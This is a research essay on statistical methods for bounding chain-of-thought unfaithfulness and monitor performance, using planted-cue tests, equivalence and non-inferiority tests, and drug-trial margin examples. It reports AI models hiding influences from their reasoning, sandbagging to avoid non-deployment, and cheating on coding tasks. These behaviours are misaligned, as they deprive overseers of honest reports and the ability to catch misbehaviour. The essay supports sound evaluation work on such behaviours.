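Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that omitting a cue doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful. They argue that a model's computation is spread over so many parts that any account in words must leave things out, so a missing cue may show only that the account is incomplete. When they tested small models, a standard planted-cue test labelled as unfaithful at least 80% of the cases where the cue influenced the answer. They then ran two other faithfulness tests on those cases. One replaced the chain of thought with three dots to see if the answer changed, and the other made the model unlearn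 single reasoning steps. For some models, more than half of the cases labelled unfaithful passed.

This is good evidence that the chain of thought affected the answer. However, a chain of thought can affect the answer and still hide the cue from a reader, so these tests don't show whether the text reveals the cue, which is what a monitor's designer would want to know.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked each model the same question many times and measured how often at least one of *k* chains of thought mentioned the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts. A model that discloses the cue only 13% of the time would reach about the same rate, because the chance of at least one disclosure in 16 independent attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Extra attempts hardly helped with other kinds of cue, which suggests that the model can report some influences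 and not others. But a monitor normally sees only one chain of thought, so the unfaithfulness rate should describe a single chain.

### Whether the cue caused the answer

The denominator should include only cases in which the cue changed the answer. Young's rule, like Chen's, infers this from one run without the cue and one run with it. But models often answer the same question differently when asked again. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 difficult science questions twice, with no cue either time. The model got 52 wrong on the first attempt, and got 16 of those right on the second. If the second prompt had contained a cue to the right answer, a tester would have counted those 16 as influenced, and as unfaithful, although the model had no influence to disclose.

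Such mistakes can substantially inflate the rate. Suppose a tester counts 100 cases as influenced by the cue, but 20 of them are chance switches. The model discloses the cue in 70 of the 80 real cases and, correctly, in none of the chance switches. The tester would report an unfaithfulness rate of 30%, when the true rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, deal with this by running each question many times with the cue and many times without. They then calculate the total effect:

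total effect = P(cued answer | cue) − P(cued answer | no cue)

Suppose a model gives the cued answer in 60% of runs with the cue and in 30% of runs without it. The total effect is 30 percentage points. Out of 100 runs with the cue, 60 end in the cued answer, and at most 30 of those would have ended that way without the cue. So the cue caused at least 30 of the 60 cued answers, or half.

The true number could be higher. If the cue stopped the model from giving the cued answer in some runs, then it caused more of the 60, and in the extreme case all of them. We can't tell whether the cue caused the answer in any particular run, because we never see the same run without the cue.

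Guan and colleagues therefore score a monitor against a minimum requirement. In this example, the monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least half of the cued answers, whichever ones they are. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this score is only an upper limit on how often the monitor detects answers that the cue really caused, and they also derive a lower limit.

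Their result also applies to the unfaithfulness rate. Among cued answers in runs with the cue, let *u* be the share whose chain of thought does not disclose the cue. Let *R* be the total effect divided by the rate of cued answers with the cue. The unfaithfulness rate among answers that the cue caused is then at most *u*/*R*, or 100% if that is smaller. In the example, *R* is 0.5. If 12 of the 60 cued answers come without disclosure, *u* is 0.2 and the limit is 40%. The rate would reach this limit if the cue caused exactly 30 answers and all 12 omissions were among them. It would be zero if all 12 omissions were among answers the model would have given anyway.

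This range comes from what the experiment cannot observe, so more runs would not narrow it. Experimenters can narrow it by choosing questions on which the model rarely gives the cued answer without the cue. If the rate without the cue were 3% instead of 30%, *R* would be 0.95 and the limit would drop to 21%. This is why Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions over multiple choice. METR used mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts.

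The choice between the two limits can change whether a score rises or falls. Fu and colleagues trained a small model to be easier to monitor, and on one kind of cue its score rose by 12 points with the upper limit for detection and fell by 6 with the lower. A developer who wants to claim that unfaithfulness is rare should use the limit that gives the model the worse score.

### When too few cases are left to report

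On many questions the cue has no effect, and those questions must be excluded. OpenAI's first rule was to keep every question on which the observed total effect was above zero. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that this rule failed because random variation puts about half of the observed effects above zero even when a cue does nothing. The test then includes many questions on which the cue never influenced the model, and counts the model's silence about the cue as a failure.

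An obvious repair is to demand a clearly positive effect, at least 1.96 times its standard error. But a question with a weak true effect can pass this hurdle only through a lucky set of runs, and the same lucky runs then make the effect look larger than it is. So OpenAI now splits the data:

1. It runs each question 30 times with the cue and 30 times without.
2. It randomly assigns 60% of the runs in each group, or 18, to a selection set and the other 12 to an estimation set.
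3. It keeps the question if the effect in the selection set passes the 1.96 hurdle.
4. It calculates the score from the estimation set alone, where the effect must again be above zero.
5. If fewer than 10% of the questions qualify, it reports no score for that test.

With 18 runs in each group, a question with true rates of 60% and 30% would need an observed difference of about 31 points, so it would qualify only about half the time. The questions that qualify are mostly those on which the cue has a very strong effect. A rate calculated from them therefore applies to strong influences and largely leaves out weaker ones, which may be more typical of ordinary use.

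OpenAI's data show why the filter was needed. One test gives the model a reason to sandbag by telling it that it will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of dangerous weapons. During the training of a frontier model, the monitorability score on this test seemed to fall. Researchers looked at the transcripts and found that many of the wrong answers late in training were probably honest mistakes. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so there was little sandbagging for a monitor to detect. From about step 600 of training onwards, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified under the new filter, and OpenAI reports no score for those steps.

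That blank removed a false alarm, but it means only that the cue rarely changed what the model did. This may be welcome, since a model that ignores stray suggestions is more reliable, but it shouldn't count as a pass because it doesn't show what the model would write when something does influence it. With no influenced cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the unfaithfulness rate is 100%. With five influenced cases and no failures, it is still 45%.

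Blanks and near-blanks are likely to be common. Outside users ran the hint-based versions of OpenAI's released tests on three open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 19% to 24% of the questions passed the filter on a set of 90 competition problems, 16% or 17% on a set of science questions, and only 3% to 5% on a larger mathematics set, which would be below OpenAI's reporting threshold. Each question takes 60 runs whether or not it passes. Different questions also pass for different models, so two models' scores on the same test may come from different sets of questions.

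A tester can get more influenced cases by pushing the model to use the cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of METR's clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a special prompt and kept only clues that the Claude models then used at least 95% of the time. But METR also noticed that the harder a prompt pushes a model towards a behaviour, the more often the chain of thought mentions it. The extra cases therefore probably overstate how faithful the model is when it uses a cue unprompted.

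### Scoring only the correct answers

Filtering by the effect of the cue is hard to avoid. Some studies of chains of thought also analyze only questions the model answered correctly. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) work out exactly how this affects the result.

Let *A* be 1 if a case is faithful and 0 if not, and let *C* be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. The average of *A* over all cases, E[*A*], is the overall faithfulness rate. The average of the product *AC* is the share of cases that are both faithful and correct, so dividing it by E[*C*] gives the faithfulness rate among correct answers. The gap between the two rates is:

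E[*AC*]/E[*C*] − E[*A*] = (E[*AC*] − E[*A*]E[*C*])/E[*C*] = Cov(*A*, *C*)/P(*C* = 1)

The faithfulness rate among correct answers minus the rate among all answers equals the covariance of faithfulness and correctness, divided by the probability of being correct. The two rates are equal if faithfulness and correctness are uncorrelated or if the model gets everything right. If faithful cases are more often correct, counting only correct answers makes the model look more faithful than it is. For a given covariance, this distortion is larger for a model that is often wrong.

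Pan and Pan tested the model GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems, and it solved 51.5% of them. They then changed one intermediate value in each problem and counted a case as faithful if the model gave the right answer to the changed version. The faithfulness rate was 50.7% over all problems and 58.1% over those the model had originally solved, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. The model did better on both the original and changed versions of problems with fewer steps, which accounts for a little over two fifths of the gap. The rest is unexplained. Three other models had smaller gaps in the same direction, though two of these could be due to chance.

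The formula applies to planted-cue tests because the algebra holds for any yes-or-no filter, but the 7.4 points do not, because Pan and Pan measured how models respond to a changed problem, not whether they disclose an influence. Some planted-cue tests, for good reasons, use only questions that the model answers correctly without help. Anthropic found that models disclosed cues less often on harder questions, so these tests may well underestimate the unfaithfulness rate on hard questions. OpenAI's filter could also bias the rate downward if models more often disclose cues that affect them strongly, but nobody has measured that covariance.

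### Whether faithfulness is the right target

Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability, because full faithfulness is too strict a requirement and may be impossible to measure. OpenAI would therefore rather not bound unfaithfulness. A model doing a long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, which leaves its chain of thought incomplete, but any monitor that knows this fact can still follow it. A perfectly faithful chain of thought can also be useless to a monitor, for example if it is in French and the monitor cannot read French.

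Their score multiplies the monitor's sensitivity by its specificity, so a monitor that flags everything gets zero, and one that guesses at random gets 0.25. An unfaithfulness rate doesn't penalize false alarms. But the score describes a model and a monitor together, so a developer who replaces the monitor has to measure it again.

METR has the strongest evidence that unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. It built a detector that received the problem and the model's chain of thought, but not the clue, and classified whether the model had used one. The detector correctly classified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of the runs without. It was about as accurate on clues so simple that the models often failed to mention them.

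These numbers probably overstate how well the detector works. The model could solve the problems used in the runs without a clue but not those used in the runs with one, so the two groups differed in more than the clue. METR also says that its prompts left odd traces in the text, which likely made detection easier. It expects simple behaviours, such as flattering a user or taking an applicant's race into account, to be much harder to detect, because a model can do them without written reasoning.

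The blogger nostalgebraist argues more generally, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, that people too leave out many of the things that influence their decisions, yet nobody concludes that human explanations are worthless. nostalgebraist also argues that tests like Turpin's show only that the answer depends on something besides the written text, which is unsurprising. (The author later called this account of Turpin's study confused, but stood by the conclusion.) The comparison with people is a fair defence of reading chains of thought, but it helps less in a safety case, where the omitted influence may be the one that matters.

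Part of the dispute is about terminology. Anthropic calls the result of a planted-cue test faithfulness, while OpenAI uses very similar tests to measure monitorability. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) also call this monitorability, and use "faithfulness" to mean how much a chain of thought helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. They trained three models to reason more briefly. Faithfulness in their sense fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models' answers became less consistent, but the models still acknowledged planted influences about as often as before unless the shortening was extreme. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the same training had harmed faithfulness or had left it intact, depending on the definition used.

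A more serious criticism applies to planted cues under either name. The outside users who measured the survival rates argue that these tests show at best how well a model communicates what affected its answer, and that only tests in which the model actually misbehaves show whether a monitor would catch it. This seems right, but tests of misbehavior have problems too. One of OpenAI's tests gives the model coding tasks with length limits that are meant to be impossible, and it counts any solution that passes as cheating. The same users found that some of the limits could be met honestly, including a 96-character limit on a task that a model solved in 93.

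Guan and colleagues also point out that as models become better behaved, there may be too little misbehaviour to measure. They hope that tests with harmless influences will still be informative about harmful ones, and the correlations they report between the two in current models give this some support.

The rate to bound depends on which premise of the safety case it has to support. A developer who relies on a monitor to stop sabotage needs a bound on how often the monitor misses sabotage, and a low rate of undisclosed cues is only indirect evidence that it rarely does. If the developer instead reads chains of thought to learn why a model acts as it does, the chains of thought need to be faithful, because a monitor can correctly predict an action from a text that gives a false reason for it.

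## How equivalence and non-inferiority tests work

Hoenig and Heisey recommend reversing the null hypothesis. Once a developer has chosen which rate to bound, the null hypothesis becomes "this model is unacceptable", and the developer has to collect enough evidence to reject it.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

Suppose a developer decides that an unfaithfulness rate of 10% or more is unacceptable, and tests a model on 100 influenced cases. The null hypothesis is that the true rate is at least 10%. If it were exactly 10%, the judge would find 4 or fewer undisclosed influences with probability 2.4%, and 5 or fewer with probability 5.8%. At the usual significance level of 5%, a model with 4 undisclosed influences passes and a model with 5 fails, even though 5 in 100 is only half the limit.

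Reversing the null hypothesis also changes what the two kinds of error mean. A Type I error is now passing an unacceptable model, and its probability stays at or below the 5% significance level however few cases the developer runs. A Type II error is failing an acceptable model, which is more likely with small samples. A model with a true rate of 5% has only a 44% chance of passing on 100 cases, but would almost certainly pass on 1,000. No model can pass on 20 cases, because a model at the limit would show no unfaithful reasoning 12% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed.

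A small sample therefore makes the test harder for the developer to pass. In an ordinary test of no difference, a small sample instead puts the people who rely on the result at risk, because the test is less likely to find a problem. Placing the burden on the developer seems fairer, since the developer decides how many cases to run and can usually run more. A developer can still make the test easy to pass by choosing a generous limit, so that choice needs its own justification.

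### From generic drugs to psychology

Drug regulators had the same problem with generic medicines. The maker of a generic has to show that the drug delivers about as much of the active substance to the blood as the original. *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* describes the usual study, in which 18 to 60 healthy volunteers take both products at different times, half starting with the generic. Investigators then compare the concentrations of the active substance in the volunteers' blood.

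*A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) describes a method that many analysts used in the 1980s, called the power approach. They declared two products equivalent if a test of the hypothesis of no difference was not significant at the 0.05 level and, usually, if the test also had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference that would matter. This is close to the detectable-difference argument that Hoenig and Heisey later rejected.

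The power approach becomes stricter as a study becomes more precise. Suppose that a difference of 5 percentage points would matter and that the estimated difference has a standard error of 1.78 points, which gives about 80% power. The product passes if the observed difference is not significant, which here means below about 3.5 points. A product that truly differs by 5 points would pass about 20% of the time. If a more precise study reduces the standard error to 0.5 points, an observed difference of only 1 point is significant, so the product fails even though the observed difference is well below 5 points.

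Schuirmann compared this approach with the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which reverses the null hypothesis. With the same 5-point margin, the noisy study passes only if the observed difference is below about 2.1 points, while the precise study passes if it is below about 4.2. A product that truly differs by 5 points passes at most 5% of the time in either study. *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures* states that the procedure does not favour samples with large standard deviations.

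The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where Schuirmann was a statistician, recommended the procedure in 1992. Under its later *Guidance for Industry*, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' averages should usually fall between 80% and 125%. These limits are equally far from a ratio of 1 on the logarithmic scale that analysts use for this comparison, because 0.8 is 1 divided by 1.25. The FDA still uses equivalence criteria and issued final guidance on them, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*, in May 2026.

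Psychologists took up the method more slowly. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost all of which based this conclusion on a non-significant result. Lakens provided a free spreadsheet and software package, with worked examples. One concerns a study in which people who had seen organic food made harsher moral judgements. A replication with 184 people found a difference of only 0.03 points on a 7-point scale. The equivalence test rejected any difference of 0.384 points or more in either direction (p = 0.004).

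### The two tests and the 90% interval

Let *D* be the true difference between two conditions, *d* the observed difference, SE its standard error and *m* the margin. The procedure has two null hypotheses:

*D* ≤ −*m*  and  *D* ≥ *m*

The tester calculates one statistic for each:

*z*₁ = (*d* + *m*)/SE  and  *z*₂ = (*d* − *m*)/SE

A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. The tester therefore rejects *D* ≤ −*m* if *z*₁ is at least 1.645, rejects *D* ≥ *m* if *z*₂ is at most −1.645, and concludes that the conditions are equivalent only after rejecting both. Multiplying by SE and rearranging gives:

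*d* − 1.645 × SE ≥ −*m*  and  *d* + 1.645 × SE ≤ *m*

The left-hand sides are the two ends of the ordinary 90% confidence interval for the difference, so running both tests at the 5% level is the same as checking that this interval lies inside the margins.

A 5% equivalence test uses a 90% interval, which leaves out 5% at each end. The two chances of error do not add up to 10%, because the true difference cannot be both below −*m* and above *m*. At most one of the two null hypotheses is true, and wrongly declaring equivalence requires rejecting that one, which happens at most 5% of the time. Some authors use a stricter test. Krishnamachari tells engineering students to check that the 95% interval lies inside the margins, which is the same procedure with an error rate of 2.5%.

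For two independent groups with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂). For averages of small samples, testers replace 1.645 with the larger value from the *t* distribution. The two margins can differ if a change in one direction matters more than a change in the other.

### One-sided questions

Sometimes only one direction matters. A developer may want to know whether a new model hides planted cues more often than its predecessor, and would welcome a decrease. A non-inferiority test keeps only one of the two tests, the one that checks whether the new model is worse by more than the margin. A claim about a single model needs only a limit on the rate, not a comparison.

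| Test | Null hypothesis | The model passes at the 5% level if |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The difference is at least *m* in one direction or the other | The 90% interval for the difference lies between −*m* and *m* |
| Non-inferiority | The new model's rate is higher by *m* or more | The upper end of that interval is below *m* |
| Single rate | The rate is at or above the limit *L* | The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is below *L* |

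The upper end of a 90% interval is also a 95% upper confidence bound, since the interval leaves out 5% at each end. In the earlier example, the judge found 10 undisclosed influences in the old model and 16 in the new one, out of 100 cases each. The 90% interval for the increase runs from about −2 to +14 percentage points. The developer can claim that the new model is less than 14 points worse, but this result does not meet a margin of 10 points.

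For a single rate with few failures, the normal approximation is poor, and testers use the binomial distribution directly. If *x* of *n* cases were unfaithful, the p-value is the probability of *x* or fewer when the true rate equals the limit:

*p* = Σ (*n* choose *k*) *L*ᵏ(1 − *L*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from 0 to *x*

The upper confidence bound is the rate at which this probability equals 0.05. The bound is 8.9% for 4 undisclosed influences in 100 cases and 10.2% for 5, so only the model with 4 passed the test with a 10% limit.

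A claim that unfaithful reasoning is rare is a claim about a single rate, so showing that a new model is no worse than an old one cannot establish it. The least faithful of the models that Young tested hid the cue in 60% of influenced cases, and a successor could be non-inferior to it and still hide the cue in more than half of such cases. A non-inferiority test is useful for the narrower purpose of showing that a change in training did not make reasoning less faithful, when a safety case already covers the old model.

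A two-sided equivalence test is appropriate when a change in either direction would be a problem. For example, patients can be harmed by too much of a drug or too little. Similarly, when a developer replaces human judges with a cheaper model judge, problems could be missed if it reports too few undisclosed influences, and a good model could be held back if it reports too many.

### A worked paraphrase test

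Suppose a developer wants to test whether a model's chain of thought contains hidden meaning. The developer gives the model 500 mathematics problems, each with a chain of thought that the model wrote earlier, and asks for the final answer. The model gets 450 right. For another 500 problems of the same kind, a second model first paraphrases the chain of thought, and the first model gets 440 right.

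Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points, from 90% to 88%. The standard error of the difference is 1.98 points, and an ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.31.

Now suppose the developer had declared a margin of 3 points. The 90% interval for the change runs from about −5.3 to +1.3 points. Its lower end is well below −3, so the test has not shown equivalence. Of the two separate tests, one rejects a gain of 3 points or more (p = 0.006), but the other does not reject a loss of 3 points or more (p = 0.31). This second p-value matches the earlier one only by coincidence.

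The developer could have predicted this failure. With 500 problems in each group and accuracy near 90%, the 90% confidence interval extends more than 3 points on either side of the observed difference, so it would have gone past the margin even if the two scores had been identical.

With 5,000 problems in each group and the same accuracy, the interval shrinks to between about −3.0 and −1.0 points. The loss is now statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.001, so an ordinary test would count the larger experiment as bad news. But the whole interval lies well inside a 5-point margin. If the developer had decided beforehand that a loss of less than 5 points was acceptable, this is a real loss that is small enough to accept. (It still misses the 3-point margin, by three hundredths of a point.)

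An ordinary test and an equivalence test can therefore agree or disagree, which gives four possible outcomes. Here they are for a margin of 5 points, with two more invented results:

| Correct with original and paraphrased text | 90% interval for the change, in points | Significant difference? | Within 5 points? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 and 448 of 500 | −3.5 to +2.7 | No | Yes | Equivalent |
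| 4,500 and 4,400 of 5,000 | −3.0 to −1.0 | Yes | Yes | A real loss, but small enough |
| 450 and 420 of 500 | −9.5 to −2.5 | Yes | No | A real loss, possibly too large |
| 450 and 440 of 500 | −5.3 to +1.3 | No | No | Inconclusive |

Lakens calls the last outcome undetermined. In an ordinary test, the result is "not significant" for both 448 and 440 correct answers, although only 448 supports a claim that paraphrasing makes little difference.

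Failing an equivalence test does not prove that a difference is unacceptable, either. In the result with 420 correct answers, the interval contains losses of both 3 and 9 points. To show that the loss exceeds the margin, the developer would need the whole interval to lie below −5.

Hidden information would show up as a loss, so a one-sided test would be enough for the developer's main question. A large gain would still matter, because it could mean that the paraphrasing model had corrected mistakes in the reasoning, and those corrections could hide a loss of useful information elsewhere. The two-sided test would detect a large net gain, but not a correction and a loss that cancelled out.

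### Using the same questions twice

In this example the two groups of problems were different. A better design uses the same 500 problems both times and records the two results for each. Some problems are hard whatever the wording, and this no longer adds noise, because only problems whose result changes affect the comparison. Let *b* be the number that the model solves only with the original text, and *c* the number that it solves only with the paraphrase. For *n* problems:

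*d* = (*c* − *b*)/*n*

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

Suppose that *b* is 20 and *c* is 10. The totals can still be 450 and 440, but the 90% interval now runs from −3.8 to −0.2 points, only a little over half as wide as before. It fits inside the 5-point margin, so a result that was inconclusive becomes evidence of equivalence without a single extra problem. (The 95% interval still includes zero, so the loss is not significant at the usual level.)

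Pairing narrows the interval more when the two results for each problem agree more closely. If the results were unrelated, we would expect *b* to be about 54 and *c* about 44, and the paired interval would be as wide as the unpaired one. In practice a model tends to solve the same problems both times, so pairing usually helps.

Pairing is harder when a developer compares two models on planted cues, because the cues may influence each model on different questions. A fully paired comparison would keep only the questions on which the cue influenced both models. These questions may be few, and they may not be typical of either model.

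When a model attempts the same problem several times, the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. If it attempts each of 500 problems 16 times, the tester has 8,000 results but still only 500 problems. Krishnamachari calls the mistake of treating such results as independent pseudoreplication, and gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million. This mistake makes the interval too narrow, which can produce a false pass in an equivalence test. The simplest remedy is to reduce each problem to one number, such as the share of attempts that succeeded, and calculate the interval across problems.

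### Equivalence tests in recent AI papers

Several AI papers from 2026 use these tests in different ways. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models in some runs but not others, and asked the models each time whether something had altered it. The main measure was AUROC, which here is the probability that a model gives a higher "something changed" score to an altered run than to an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5.

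Over 11,216 pairs of runs the AUROC was about 0.5007. Instead of choosing a margin in advance, Ferrara reports the tightest margin that the data support:

tightest margin = (observed AUROC − 0.5) + 1.645 × SE

This is the upper end of the 90% interval, measured from chance. It is 0.11 percentage points at the 5% level, and 0.125 (p < 0.01) and 0.15 (p < 0.0001) at stricter levels. The data do not exclude an advantage of 0.1 points (p = 0.081). A two-sided test makes sense here because reliably wrong answers would also reveal something about the model's computation.

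Nobody can accuse Ferrara of choosing a convenient margin, but a test in this form cannot fail, because every data set supports some margin. A tiny experiment would support a wide one. Ferrara therefore still has to argue that the margin is small enough, and does so by pointing out that an AUROC of 50.1% would put only one extra case in a thousand in the right order, which no monitoring scheme could use. That argument is convincing. It also explains why it matters little that the 95% interval for the models' ability to tell the runs apart lies just above zero, since an effect can be statistically significant and still negligible.

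The bound covers only two of the eight models, which supplied all 11,216 pairs. The experiment that covered all eight has only 508 pairs, and its interval is about 19 times as wide. The bound also accounts only for chance variation, not for uncertainty about how to score the answers, which can be much larger. Ferrara left out pairs in which a model's answer was unreadable, and found that counting those answers as "no evidence of a change" would shift the estimate by about 32 times its own size and reverse its sign.

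*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about one subject. One experiment tested whether editing a model's weights could remove the misalignment more than it removed the model's ability to portray a bad character. Before the run, Nadaf set a margin of 0.4 standard deviations, below which a difference between the two effects would count as negligible. The test would pass if the 95% interval for the difference lay entirely between −0.4 and 0.4. The interval ran from −0.33 to 0.14, so the test passed.

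That calculation treated 195 test items as independent, but they came from only 75 prompts and their paraphrases. When Nadaf recalculated with one value per prompt, the interval no longer fitted inside the band. Because the band was already fixed, Nadaf could not widen it to fit the new interval. The paper therefore withdraws the bound and reports only that it found no difference.

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) uses a paired non-inferiority test to measure how much training data a model needs. Brom trained an open-weight model for routine software decisions on increasing numbers of labelled examples and compared it with a commercial model on the same items. The open model needed between 250 and 8,000 examples to become non-inferior, depending on the subject, and never did so on the fact-checking dataset LIAR2. A non-inferiority test is a sensible choice here because a non-significant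 difference is easiest to obtain with a small test set. One drawback of the design is that each additional training size gives the model another chance to pass by luck.

A weaker example is *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which tested whether encouraging models to reason longer helps them solve puzzles that require long sequences of exact moves. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, and an equivalence test with a 5-point margin passed for the models reported. Each test compared only three runs per condition.

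Three runs is a very small sample, and the runs were not independent. The models ran at temperature zero, which is meant to make them give the same answer every time, so the runs differed only because of small irregularities in the servers and hardware. The variation between runs therefore does not measure how much the result would change with different puzzles. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and call the equivalence claim "suggestive", but the main text reports the claim without that caveat.

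The conclusion may well be right. GPT-4o solved 28.3% of the harder puzzles normally and 29.1% with encouragement. If half of the full set of 5,000 puzzles were in the harder group, an unpaired 90% interval for the difference would run from about −1.3 to +2.9 points, well inside the margin. A paired test would probably have been more precise and would have required no further model runs, but Guo and colleagues had not kept a record linking each puzzle's results across the two conditions.

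## Choosing the margin

Choosing the margin requires a value judgement that statistics cannot provide. Fleming (2007) describes the purpose of a non-inferiority trial as ruling out that a new treatment is "unacceptably worse" than the standard one, and the margin is a decision about how much worse is unacceptable.

That judgement can decide the result. A model that hides the cue in 5 of 100 influenced cases fails if the limit is 10%. If the limit is 70%, a model passes even when it hides the cue in 60 of 100 cases, which was the rate of the least faithful model in Young's study. Both tests are statistically correct, but they set very different standards for what is unacceptable, so a developer who is free to pick any limit can get almost any model through.

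### How drug regulators choose a margin

Non-inferiority trials exist largely because it is often unethical to give a placebo to patients who could have an effective treatment. Investigators compare the new drug with the existing one instead. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes a two-step method for choosing the margin in such a trial.

The investigators begin by estimating the existing treatment's whole effect relative to a placebo. The FDA calls this effect M1. To be cautious, investigators usually estimate it as the lower end of the 95% confidence interval from earlier placebo-controlled trials. A new drug that is worse than the existing one by all of M1 might do nothing, so the margin cannot be larger than M1. The investigators then judge how much of the effect patients could acceptably lose. They normally use this smaller number, which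 the FDA calls M2, as the margin.

Streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, became the standard against which investigators tested newer ones. In the pooled placebo-controlled trials, it lowered mortality after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1 points. The newer drug reteplase was required on clinical grounds to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial comparing the two drugs ruled out an increase in mortality of that size, and reteplase went on the market.

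M1 comes from old trials, so the method works only if the existing treatment is still as effective as it was then. The FDA calls this the constancy assumption. It failed for streptokinase in one respect: death rates in the placebo groups were falling over time, so a margin of a fixed number of percentage points would have become too generous. For later drugs of this kind, investigators set the margin as a ratio of death rates. A trial without a placebo group also cannot show whether it was able to detect a difference, and careless work makes two drugs look more alike. (Known unfaithful cases, or positive controls, address the same weakness in a faithfulness test.)

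M2 is supposed to be a clinical judgement, but the cost of the trial also influences it. The FDA says that large cardiovascular trials rarely use a margin that requires the new drug to keep more than half of the control drug's benefit, even where a stricter margin would be clinically reasonable, because the trial would then be too large to run. The margin can be wider if the new drug has fewer side effects, and it should be narrower if treatment failure means death. For antibiotics, whose effects are large, investigators commonly choose a margin of 10 to 15 percentage points.

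The guidance builds on two guidelines from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). It refers to ICH E9 on fixing the margin in advance, and to ICH E10 on when a placebo is ethical and which other designs to consider if the margin would have to be so small that the trial would be too large to run.

An AI developer could apply both steps to a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. A monitor that sees only the model's actions would take the place of the placebo. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that the actions-only monitor does far worse. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) want developers to publish this difference, which they call uplift.

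Suppose a monitor catches 50% of an old model's harmful acts from the actions alone, and 80% when it can also read the chain of thought, so reading it adds 30 percentage points. If the developer allowed detection to fall by 30 points with a new model, that model could pass even if its chain of thought were worthless to the monitor. A developer who wanted to keep at least two thirds of the benefit would set the margin at 10 points. Developers have an advantage over drug companies because they can also run the actions-only monitor on the new model and measure the benefit again, instead of assuming it has stayed the same.

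### The BLISTER trial and its 37-point margin

Bullous pemphigoid is a disease that causes itchy blisters, mostly in people over 70. The standard treatment is prednisolone, a steroid with serious side effects in elderly patients. *Doxycycline versus prednisolone as an initial treatment strategy for bullous pemphigoid* (Williams, Wojnarowska and colleagues, 2017) reports the BLISTER trial, which compared prednisolone with the antibiotic doxycycline in 253 patients. Treatment counted as a success if a patient had three or fewer blisters after six weeks. The margin was 37 percentage points.

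The investigators thought doxycycline would be safer but less effective. They expected success rates of about 95% with prednisolone and 70% with doxycycline, a difference of 25 points, and added 12 points to allow for chance. They explain that the disease is rare and the patients very old, so a margin closer to 25 would have required an unrealistically large trial. A trial of their planned size needs an allowance of almost exactly 12 points to have an 80% chance of passing if doxycycline really is 25 points worse. The investigators therefore based the margin on the expected result and the number of available patients, whereas the FDA's method would require basing it on the effect of prednisolone over a placebo.

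In a survey before the trial, most UK dermatologists were willing to accept a 25% reduction in early blister control if serious side effects fell by at least 20%.

Doxycycline succeeded in 83 of 112 patients (74%) and prednisolone in 92 of 101 (91%). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 18.6 points, with a 90% interval from 11.1 to 26.1. The upper end was below the margin of 37 points, so Williams and colleagues concluded that doxycycline was non-inferior. With a margin of 25 points, the same data would have narrowly failed to show non-inferiority.

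"Non-inferior" here meant only that doxycycline's success rate was less than 37 points lower. The whole interval lies above zero, so the trial also showed that doxycycline controls blisters less well. The trial team's own Centre of Evidence Based Dermatology describes doxycycline to the public as "not quite so effective in the short term". An NHS commentary on the trial calls the evidence for non-inferiority subjective because it depends on where the boundary lies. The investigators' full report, *A randomised controlled trial to compare the safety, effectiveness and cost effectiveness*, lists the wide margin as a limitation.

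The definition of success mattered as much as the margin. The main analysis counted patients as successes even if their doctors had changed the treatment because it was not working. When the investigators counted only patients whose treatment had stayed the same, the success rates were 54% and 85%, and the interval for the difference ran from 22.5 to 41.2 points. Doxycycline therefore did not meet even the 37-point margin under that definition.

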